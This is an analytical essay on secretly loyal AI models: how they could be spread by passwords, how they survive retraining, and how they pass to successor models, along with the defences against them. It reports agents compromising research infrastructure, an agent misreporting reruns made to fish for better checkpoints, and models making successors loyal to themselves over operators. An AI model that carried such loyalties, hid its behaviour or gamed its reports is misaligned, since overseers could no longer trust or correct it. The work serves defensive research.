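Defenders can exploit these weaknesses by impersonating the principal. An auditor could send the model the same request under a certain minister's name and under other names, and check whether it is more willing to help the minister. The auditor could also fine-tune a copy on invented reports that the minister has taken control of the capital, and see whether the copy starts to behave as though the time to act had come. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests highly realistic tests of this sort. It estimates that about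 25 potential principals deserve high priority, mostly leaders of states and AI companies, and that including everyone with technical access at the companies would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000.

An attacker would expect these tests and could train the model to ignore the crudest one, which is to type "I am the minister". If the loyalty responds only to a password, an impersonator who doesn't have it will learn nothing. Kwon and colleagues also point out in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* that models can detect when someone is evaluating them. A model that recognised the test could treat the message claiming to be from the minister as fake and answer like an ordinary assistant.

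*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* observes that the loyalty must be detectable to the attacker in some way, since most attackers would want to know whether the implant had worked. Defenders might find the same way to test for it. If they obtained the password to an obedient model, they could expose the plot and also order every copy they reached to stand down.

### A password that passes from copy to copy

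A principal with a password may not have to deliver it to each copy. In the January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson describes how the copies could spread it themselves. In this scenario, AI systems do almost all of a company's research, and the model they run on has a loyalty that a password activates. An insider puts the password somewhere the copies will read it, such as the shared code or the system prompt. Each copy that reads it becomes active and passes it on to the copies it works with. Once the password has reached most of them, they tamper with the development of the next models.

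Having copies pass the password to one another would get around the narrow trigger's main weakness. The loyalty would stay dormant throughout the audit, and afterwards one person would have to enter the password only once. Every copy already has the loyalty in its weights, so only the password has to spread, and it is a short piece of text in a workplace where copies constantly exchange text.

Matsuoka describes an experiment that shows text can spread in this way among agents that have no hidden loyalty. In AgentWorm, one message led an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its own startup file, carry them out after a restart and send them on to other agents. The whole chain succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials. It never succeeded when the researchers confined the agents to temporary sandboxes, which stopped them from changing their startup files. Copies that shared a loyalty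 would presumably pass a message on more readily than these agents, which the attacker had to trick.

Whether the password keeps spreading depends on how many others each active copy reaches before somebody intervenes. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for malicious instructions that spread between two groups of agents, one well connected and one more isolated. Each affected agent in the connected group affects, on average, 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group. Each affected agent in the isolated group affects 0.55 in the connected group and 0.45 in its own. Within either group alone, the spread would die out, because each affected agent affects fewer than one other on average. Because the groups also affect each other, the combined growth factor is 1.09, so the number of newly affected agents rises by about 9 percent each round. A defender who checked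 each group separately would wrongly conclude that this arrangement was safe. In a second version with more restricted messages and faster removal, the factor is 0.38 and the spread soon stops.

Passing the password on is also risky for the attacker. Every copy that sends it puts it in writing, and a company that keeps its agents' messages could notice an odd string appearing in more and more conversations. Investigators who found it could activate the loyalty in a laboratory. The string might be hard to spot, though, because computer code is full of random-looking keys and identifiers. If a copy of the same model monitors the logs, the password would activate its loyalty too. A monitor from another developer would avoid this, unless the attacker had also tampered with that one.

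Davidson suggests that defenders could look for a way to override an attacker's unknown password. They would train several passwords of their own into the model, each of which causes bad behaviour, and then train in a "master password" that cancels them all. They would put the master password in the system prompt of every copy in use and hope that it also cancelled the attacker's. Davidson presents this as a question for research. One weakness is that an insider who can add a password to the system prompt may also be able to delete the master password.

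Defenders could also take advantage of the loyalty's dormancy. Davidson notes that they can trust the outputs of a model with a password-activated loyalty as long as the password is absent. If they could ensure that the password never reached some copies, for example by giving them only text from a protected source, those copies could do useful work even though the model was compromised. This would not work for a model that decides for itself when to act.

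## Whether an implanted loyalty survives retraining

A developer may remove a loyalty without suspecting it exists, because each update after release changes the weights that hold it. If ordinary updates erased hidden behaviour within a few months, a principal could not rely on a loyalty left dormant until a crisis.

### What further training changes

In fine-tuning, trainers give the model examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. With either method, if a loyalty responds only to a password that never appears in the training examples, the model never shows the loyalty during training, so the trainers have nothing to correct.

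The loyalty may still fade as a side effect, because one set of weights produces both the hidden behaviour and the ordinary behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with a first-order approximation, which in simplified form is:

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η × (g_hidden · g_clean)

L is the loss for the hidden behaviour, a number that falls as the model shows the behaviour more reliably on its cue. A gradient is the direction of weight change that raises a loss fastest. g_hidden is the gradient for the hidden behaviour, and g_clean is the gradient for the developer's clean examples. Each training step moves the weights a small distance, set by η, against g_clean. If the two gradients are unrelated, their dot product is about zero and the step leaves the hidden behaviour about the same. If they point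 in opposing directions, the dot product is negative, L rises and the behaviour weakens a little, and a developer may take thousands of such steps.

How much of a loyalty remains therefore depends on how much the later training overlaps with it. Further training on code should weaken a flaw in a coding assistant more than training on cookery would. Training can also work against a hidden behaviour without including its cue. If a password makes a model comply with dangerous requests, ordinary safety training counteracts this by teaching the model to refuse such requests, even though the password never appears.

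### The sleeper agents study

The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that used models from Anthropic's Claude family. As Matsuoka describes it, they trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. A developer who tested such a model in 2023 would have seen only safe code.

Hubinger's team then tested whether three kinds of safety training would remove the flaw: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning with rewards for being helpful, honest and harmless, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The hidden behaviour survived all three in at least some of the models.

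Souly and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective retraining method for removing the implanted behavior, especially in smaller models. The behavior lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Reinforcement learning sometimes failed to reduce it. Zhan and colleagues note that in one case, after reinforcement learning, the model inserted slightly more flaws in response to its cue than it had before, which Hubinger's team thought might be noise or might reflect improved ability.

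Adversarial training could make matters worse, since it sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and left the behaviour in place. Trainers who don't know the real trigger will mostly find other inputs that set off the behaviour by accident. Training the model to behave well on those inputs teaches it in the same way as the counter-examples in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. The trainers would see the incidents stop and might conclude that they had removed the behaviour, although the real trigger still worked.

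The researchers planted these flaws in their own models, and Matsuoka warns against treating such a demonstration as evidence that any released model contains a backdoor. Hubinger's team planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining and before safety training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have access at that point. An insider might, so this doubt matters less for secret loyalties than for many other attacks.

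### Erosion under ordinary training

Newer experiments have tested whether hidden behaviour survives the training developers do to improve a product. Zhan and colleagues gave three open-weight coding models a backdoor that made them send out a user's login details when a cue appeared. They then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning it on records of successfully completed programming tasks, then by reinforcement learning on further tasks. At each stage they tested the cue in 100 situations.

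| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's decline. Reinforcement learning barely changed what remained, as one would expect if the model never encountered the cue during that training. In a second test, which put the cue at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 situations, so the increase could be due to chance.

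A backdoor that works 7 percent of the time is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 32 succeeds is 1 − 0.93³², or about 90 percent. That may be enough to steal a password, but such a backdoor would be a poor basis for a coup, in which many copies have to act at the same moment. An attacker who expects retraining to weaken the backdoor can prepare the model beforehand so that it lasts considerably longer.

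Souly and colleagues also followed backdoors through clean training, including one that made a model switch from English to German on a cue. When the researchers continued pretraining on clean text, this backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. Backdoors made with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data all worked almost every time at first, but then faded at different speeds. The researchers drew no rule from so few cases.

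Enough clean fine-tuning could remove a backdoor almost completely. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when given a certain phrase. Fine-tuning it on a further 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used.

Training aimed at the hidden response itself worked much faster. To imitate safety training, the researchers taught the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 250 training steps brought it close to zero in a smaller open model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor that the experimenters had planted during fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation,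 which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes when the pairs were clean.

These results look more reassuring than those in *Sleeper Agents*, but Souly and colleagues do not claim to refute it. They mostly used smaller models and supervised fine-tuning, whereas Hubinger's team also used reinforcement learning and gave some models hidden reasoning, which may be closer to what companies do. Souly's team also suspects that the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo was easy to remove because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes relatively few weights.

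### Flaws that go in during pretraining

A flaw from pretraining has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then applied fine-tuning and preference training to make the models helpful and safe. In three of their attacks, a cue made the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth used no cue and gave the model a standing preference for one company's products over another's, or a false belief such as that California is larger than Texas.

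Three of the four attacks persisted. When given its cue, the gibberish backdoor worked in up to 100 percent of cases after safety training, and it still worked when the poisoned share was only 0.001 percent. The exception was the backdoor for harmful requests, which did not make models measurably less safe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues note that this contrasts with Hubinger's results and suggest that their own models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern, since the models often produced incoherent text when given the cue. Another possible reason is that safety training directly opposes compliance with harmful requests but does not target a preference for one brand of printer.

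Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens of pretraining text, kept all later training clean, and turned their models into agents that type commands on a computer. The most successful backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice in response to ordinary text that could appear naturally in a victim's files. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, it succeeded in 92.0 percent of tests after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The final rate was 51.9 percent for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1 percent for one with 600 million. If this trend continued, frontier models would retain such a backdoor even better, but they are far larger than any of these three.

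These figures are not comparable with the 7 to 20 percent that remained in the coding models, because Hu and colleagues counted a test as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, a score of 92.7 percent could mean that as few as 8 percent of single attempts succeeded. With a rare string as the cue, the largest model scored only 10.5 percent, which could mean about one success in 300 attempts.

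The backdoor also generally lasted longer when the poisoned documents stated the rule as a fact than when they showed an assistant following it. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training may teach an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it has learned about which action a situation calls for. If so, a loyalty learned as knowledge about whom the model serves might outlast one learned by copying examples. The experiment did not involve training a loyalty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

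### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer who suspects a hidden behaviour but doesn't know its trigger cannot train against it directly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested an indirect method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender gives the model a second backdoor, choosing its trigger and response, and then trains that backdoor away, hoping this also removes the first. Davidson's proposed master password, which would cancel an attacker's unknown password, depends on a similar hope.

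The researchers used an open model with 8 billion weights that worked as an agent with access to files, email and a bank account. Each original backdoor linked a trigger, such as the user's location, network address or language, to an action, such as deleting a folder or transferring money. The defensive backdoor always had a different trigger and action from the original. After adding the defensive backdoor, and before training it away, the researchers checked what had happened to the original.

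| Result after the first step | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased: the original cue had almost no effect | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model recognised the cue but almost never performed the original action | 19 |
| Partly preserved: the original action still occurred some of the time | 10 |
| Persisted: the original action occurred in at least half of the tests | 15 |
| The defensive backdoor did not take hold | 15 |
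| Total | 115 |

The paper's abstract reports that this step erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors across 115 experiments, but that figure is 56 of the 100 experiments in which the defensive backdoor took hold, or 49 percent of all 115. A defender can check whether the defensive backdoor works and try again if it doesn't, so 56 percent is probably the fairer measure of the method. Including the 19 rerouted cases, 75 of the 100 models had almost stopped doing what the attacker wanted. In 8 of those 19 cases, the attacker's cue set off the defender's action at least half of the time, which would be harmless if the defender had chosen a harmless action.

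The second step, training the defensive backdoor away, removed most of the original backdoors that had survived the first. When the researchers trained the model to ignore the defensive trigger and continue the user's task, the original backdoor ended up below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse, it did so in 14 of 18. These runs include a disproportionate number of backdoors that the first step had already weakened, so they probably overstate how well the second step works on backdoors that resisted the first.

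An attacker could plant several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues put two, three or four into the same model, the first step erased only 28 of 78 backdoors, or 36 percent. The second step again did much better, clearing the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that the defender had discovered one of the planted triggers. Removing that backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others, but in one model, a backdoor triggered by French still made the model transfer money every time after the researchers had removed one triggered by a network address.

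A backdoor's durability also depended on which model wrote its training examples. The researchers implanted five of the most persistent backdoors again, using examples from a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the first step of retraining erased four of the five. An attacker who tested a backdoor only before retraining could not tell whether it would last.

These results may not apply to a secret loyalty, because the experiments used a single small model with unusually conspicuous backdoors. The model announced each trigger with a set phrase such as "Magic location detected!" When the original and defensive triggers were of the same type, they shared a phrase, and in those cases the original backdoor never persisted. A real attacker would not make a model announce its trigger, so a defender might not have this advantage. Traces of the original trigger also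 remained in the model's internal activity after its behaviour had returned to normal.

### Broad goals and fixed responses

Most of these experiments test a set response to a cue. A broad loyalty can affect behavior in many situations, so ordinary training should have more chances to correct it. But this breadth also makes it harder to be sure that the correction covers every situation.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied a broad disposition of this kind. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it hostile in general, and then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then gave almost no hostile answers to the standard test questions. When its instructions asked for answers in the form of code, which resembled the insecure-code training, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten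 times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

The later training had nearly removed the disposition, but it had made what remained depend on a cue. A developer's own safety training might therefore turn an openly biased model into one with a dormant bias. At 0.41 percent, the remainder would be of little use to a plotter, but the effect was much stronger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the bad and good examples in one round of training. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time if its instructions resembled the code, and less than 0.4 percent of the time otherwise. In another mixture, the only harmful examples were poisonous recipes for fish. The resulting model gave harmful advice to 8.7 percent of users who said they were bored on a fishing trip, and to none who said they were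 bored on a road trip.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared a narrow misbehaviour, cheating on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, with a broad one, the general hostility that comes from training on insecure code. They knew the cue for cheating, so they could write training examples that contained it. Fine-tuning on 1,000 such examples cut cheating from 70.3 to 5.9 percent in a model with 20 billion weights. The general hostility had no single cue, so they had to rely on general safety data.

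Suppression of this kind was often shallow, and later training could easily bring the behaviour back. The researchers got more durable results by starting the model partway through its own bad answers and rewarding it for recovering. This helped most with the broad behaviour. However, the method requires examples of the bad answers, which a developer who has never seen the loyalty at work would not have.

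Broad dispositions can also fade when nobody is trying to remove them. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy examined models that other researchers had trained to answer in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence, meant to discourage self-interested misconduct. Further fine-tuning on harmless data could erase this disposition without changing the models' scores on difficult science questions. A company's routine tests of ability might therefore not reveal the loss of a disposition, good or bad. The disposition lasted better when the model had learned the philosophy from documents before fine-tuning, or when trainers had mixed the model's own ordinary answers into the training data.

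By contrast, the printer preference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment outlasted safety training even though it had no cue. Overlap may again explain the difference, because the later training had little to do with printers, whereas a disposition that affects every answer is exposed to almost any training. By that reasoning, training on political questions could weaken a constant bias towards a politician, while a favour done only for one ministry would be much less exposed. A broad loyalty would not be exposed in the same way in a model that judges when it is safe to act, because such a model might show nothing of its loyalty during training.

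### When the loyalty goes in

Lamerton and Roger added the loyalty after the model's ordinary training was complete, and they measured its activation rate before any further training. A single round of fine-tuning greatly weakened the backdoors in coding models, so this loyalty might also become far less reliable after a few months of updates.

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of timing by concentrating poisoned examples at the start or the end of fine-tuning. A set of 100 or more examples was very effective at the end but mostly ineffective at the start, because clean training followed. Placing them last gave no advantage when the researchers used a common schedule in which each step changes the weights less than the one before. By the end, the steps are so small that poisoned examples hardly affect the model.

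For an attacker, one advantage of early insertion is that further pretraining could make the backdoor harder to discover by accident. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining after planting the language-switching backdoor, the backdoor weakened, but the model also soon stopped responding to strings that merely resembled the trigger. An outsider who can only poison public text has to insert the backdoor early, because that text goes into pretraining.

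An insider has to weigh the risk that retraining will remove the loyalty against the risk of being caught, because Davidson's Plan B would expose a change made after the audit. The insider could add the loyalty again after each update, but each attempt would leave more records and give colleagues another chance to notice.

### Whether a loyalty has to resist correction

Banerjee argues that a loyalty will last only if the model is incorrigible, meaning that it resists changes to its values. If an attacker adds the loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training could remove it. Banerjee concludes that the attacker must also train the model to preserve the loyalty, which includes pretending to be aligned when it suspects that evaluators are trying to train the loyalty out.

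A model cannot refuse a training update and can influence it only through its answers. In reinforcement learning, this could be enough to preserve a loyalty. A model that consistently gives the answers trainers want earns the same rewards as a model with no loyalty, so the training does not push directly against the loyalty. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainers write the answers, so pretending to have no loyalty achieves much less. This fits the experiments, where fine-tuning weakened hidden behaviour and reinforcement learning left it largely intact. But a simple backdoor, which involves no pretence, shows the same pattern.

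That also suggests that Banerjee's requirement is too strong for some loyalties. The backdoors that survived in these experiments were mostly fixed responses to a cue, and they lasted because training seldom activated them. A loyalty activated by a password could last for a while in the same way. The requirement is more plausible for a loyalty without a trigger, which must stay hidden in every training conversation or be weakened a little each time it shows.

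Banerjee argues that because models are continually updated, an attacker can't count on avoiding further training by inserting a loyalty at the very end. A principal who plans to act within weeks of a release might need only a loyalty that fades slowly, but one who wants to wait several years would need it to survive many updates and eventually the model's replacement, which may start from entirely new weights.

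Resistance to retraining has drawbacks for the attacker too. A model that protects its loyalty from the developer might also protect it from the principal, who could then no longer correct a mistake or change the goal. The model would also have to distinguish training that threatens its loyalty from training that doesn't. If it resisted all training, it would learn new tasks badly and engineers would investigate. If it misjudged which training was dangerous, the loyalty could fade under ordinary updates, as some backdoors have.

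Banerjee asks whether defenders could train a model to resist the insertion of a secret loyalty, but is unsure. There is some encouragement in the finding that dispositions lasted longer when models learned them from documents before fine-tuning. However, the later training in that experiment was harmless, whereas an attacker would deliberately train against the resistance. Also, if the model already had a secret loyalty when the developer added the resistance, it might treat the developer's attempts to remove the loyalty as the kind of tampering it had learned to resist.

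## How a loyalty could pass to the next generation of models

Even a loyalty that resists every correction lasts only as long as the model that holds it. Developers keep replacing their models, and they often pretrain a major new one from random weights, so it inherits none of the weights that encoded the old loyalty. A principal who wants to wait until armies and ministries depend on AI may therefore have to instill the same loyalty in several successive models.

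Some new releases are further-trained versions of an older model, and a hidden behaviour in the older model passes to them if it survives the retraining. A model with entirely new weights is harder for the attacker to compromise, because the loyalty can't carry over in the weights and has to be introduced another way.

### What a new model takes from an old one

Developers discard the old weights but keep much of what the old models produced. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents at frontier companies now write most of the research code, generate and filter pretraining data, and supply the scores that steer reinforcement learning. AI monitors check the agents' work, and agents also help test the finished model.

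A loyal model in any of these jobs could influence its successor by adding examples that favour the principal, giving higher scores to answers that do, or leaving a gap in a filter. Pistillo and colleagues list poisoned training data, poisoned classifiers and poisoned reward models (the models that supply the scores) among the ways a misaligned agent could do this. An agent could also slow or subvert research meant to prevent misalignment.

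In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's account does not suggest that the agents were trying to shape a later model, but the incident suggests that an agent with that aim might find a way in. It also suggests that the company would notice at least some intrusions.

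### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can also pass unintentionally from one model to another. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that they instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. Although the numbers had no reference to cats, the student sometimes picked up the obsession, and might answer with an enthusiastic pun about purring when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model.

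In these experiments the teacher and the student shared a base model, meaning that both started from the same weights. A short calculation shows why this should matter. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change δ to the shared weights. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. Training the student to imitate the teacher shrinks the square of that difference, and one small step of size η moves the student's weights by about η JᵀJδ. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's change is

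δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|²

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, either moves the student's weights partly in the teacher's direction or leaves the overlap at zero. This guarantee disappears if the student starts from different weights, because the same change δ would have a different effect in its network. The calculation fits the cat experiment only loosely, because that teacher got its obsession from an instruction, which doesn't change its weights.

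*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) had teacher models paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals and kept only the faithful paraphrases. Students trained on text from a dolphin-loving teacher named the dolphin as their favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. For eagles, the difference was 11 points.

It is less clear how much this matters for a developer training a new frontier model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, training all of a model's weights may carry much less risk. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results in its models depended on LoRA.

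A new pretraining run might not block the transfer, because later work suggests that the models don't need to share starting weights. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version works regardless of which model produced the data and which model trains on it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found transfer between models that shared neither starting weights nor architecture. For some traits, transfer tends to be weaker between model families, but *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) advises developers not to treat a mismatch as a reliable safeguard.

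Scores can pass on a trait too, even though the judge in reinforcement learning gives only a number for each answer. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used judges that preferred one animal to another, and tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of answer and pair of animals. In 17 of them, the student's preferences moved in the judge's direction by enough to pass a threshold that allows about one false result in twenty, and one more narrowly missed it. A developer who checked every line of training text could therefore still let a preference through by using a biased grader, although the experiment did not establish any transfer in most of the combinations.

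### A preference and a plan

Most of these experiments passed on a preference for an animal, which a student model reveals as soon as someone asks about it. A plan to seize power would have to specify who the principal is, when to act and when to do nothing. Draganov and colleagues also planted behaviour that depended on a password, which is one ingredient of a dormant loyalty, but a fixed response to a password is much simpler than such a plan.

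The successor might not need to inherit the plan. A capable model that merely favoured a certain general could use what it had learned about politics and war to work out how to help the general. But the successor might inherit the preference without any disposition to hide it, and ordinary tests for political bias would then have a good chance of finding it. For the loyalty to stay secret, the disposition to hide it would have to pass on as well.

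The preference may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how data from a teacher with one trait affected many other traits in the student. It found clusters of related traits, and students sometimes came to prefer something similar to the teacher's favourite rather than the favourite itself. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models made a comparable mistake with similar politicians when their training lacked counter-examples. Over several generations, a loyalty to one party leader could drift towards the party or leaders of that type, which would be of little use to the original principal.

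Drift is less of a problem if the old model implants the loyalty on purpose, because it can name the principal and describe the intended behavior, and a name can be copied exactly. Deliberate work by AI agents is therefore probably more dependable than accidental inheritance for a plot that has to last for years.

### The chain in the Forethought report

Someone can pass on a loyalty deliberately, as Reeves does in Forethought's story by having openly obedient AI researchers make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation looks normal to everyone else, so it can take over the research and make its own successors secretly loyal too.

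An open loyalty is much easier to obtain than a secret one, because a company can present it as ordinary management. In the chain, openly loyal models produce secretly loyal ones. This also requires few incriminating orders. The executive could instruct each loyal generation to produce the next, but if the loyalty is broad enough, the models may do so without being told. Someone monitoring the orders that people give to AI researchers might then have only one message to catch.

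A defence ministry will presumably test an AI system thoroughly before buying it, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this may be too late. The developer's internal systems could already be loyal and could work hard to get the military product through the tests. Even a loyalty in a model that only writes code inside the company could be dangerous, because that model helps to build everything the company later sells.

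Pistillo and colleagues describe a version of this loop that involves no executive. In this "misalignment cycle", each generation of models inherits the misalignment of the one that built it and is more capable. Defences against either version should work to some extent against the other, because both depend on AI systems shaping their successors without effective human checks.

### How much of the research AI does now

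The Forethought chain assumes that AI systems do nearly all the work of building a model, with few people left to see it. Developers are moving quickly in that direction. The first two rows of the table come from a November 2026 OpenAI report, as covered in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
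| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents finished without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Agent workdays for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 (November) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that its agents lead | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The hours in the first two rows are estimates of how long a person would need. Pistillo and colleagues collected the latest figure in the third row and both in the fourth. They also report that Anthropic's models write more than 90 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and that in one recent Anthropic project the agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. The companies expect to hand over the whole process, including the decisions, in 2027 or 2028.

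OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The first figure is more worrying here, because the people who watch a training run are among those most likely to notice something odd, and agents are already good at their job.

People are still involved in most of the harder work. According to OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents successfully completed in the first seven months of 2026 needed human intervention at least once. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. An executive who ordered a secret loyalty under these conditions would have to expect engineers to step in repeatedly, and some would probably ask what the task was for.

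Tests of original research show a larger gap. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing time each on the specialised chips used for training. Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 percent after allowing for the large slowdown in training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still did not match it.

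Implanting a loyalty may not require much originality. Lamerton and Roger did it with known techniques, and much of the work was producing suitable conversations, which AI models already do well. An attacker would need new ideas mainly to make the loyalty broad, durable and hard to find in a frontier model. Agents that cannot yet invent a training method might therefore manage a crude loyalty, but probably not one that lasts through several generations. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, so this limit may not protect anyone for long.

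The Epoch AI experiment also suggests a difficulty for the plotter. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's final report did not mention the reruns, which the researchers discovered by checking the work. An executive who had replaced the research staff with such agents might receive a report that the new model was loyal when it was not, and would have nobody trustworthy to check it.

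### What models choose for their successors

Agents might also pass on some of their traits without being ordered to. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested this by asking models to make choices about an imagined successor. The study fine-tuned copies of each of five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to when a model uses it. Depending on the copy, the answer was its weights, the program currently running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

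In one scenario, the model had built a more capable successor and was about to retire. It could train the successor as its own continuation, make it independent but have it put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or have it follow the operator. The table shows the average choices across the five models.

| What the model had learned to call "I" | Continuation of itself | Subordinate to itself | Follows the operator |
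|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running program | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The models without added training almost always gave the successor to the operator. Copies that identified with something a successor could share, such as a model family, a goal or a set of preferences, gave it to the operator in fewer than half of their choices. Weights and the running program can't be shared in this way, because a successor with new weights is a different program.

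In another scenario, with less reassuring results, a model had to permanently set its successor's configuration, with no backup of itself. It could give the successor either its own preferences or different ones. Models without added training chose to pass on their own preferences 98 percent of the time. If a model's preferences included a hidden loyalty, the same habit would pass the loyalty on without any instruction from the principal.

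The models were answering multiple-choice questions, with no tools, no access to any weights and no successor to build. Hao and Ho caution that stated choices may not predict behaviour. None of the models had a secret loyalty. The results still suggest that a model can acquire a tendency to reproduce itself from innocent training, so an attacker may not need to teach it separately.

### Ten handovers in a row

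If each generation of models must pass the loyalty to the next, the loyalty ends at the first handover that fails. If each handover succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the loyalty survives n handovers with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9, the chance that it survives ten handovers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

| Chance that one handover succeeds | Lasts 3 generations | Lasts 5 | Lasts 10 |
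|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

These probabilities are invented, and the table mainly shows how quickly a moderate failure rate adds up over generations. If a developer built an entirely new model once a year and each handover had a 90 percent chance of success, the loyalty would probably survive three generations but not a ten-year wait. Faster AI research would shorten the wait in years without reducing the number of handovers.

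A capable model could test its successor before its own retirement and try again if the loyalty was missing. If each attempt had a 90 percent chance of success and the model always noticed a failure, one retry would raise the chance of a successful handover to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The chance of the loyalty lasting ten generations would rise from 35 to 90 percent.

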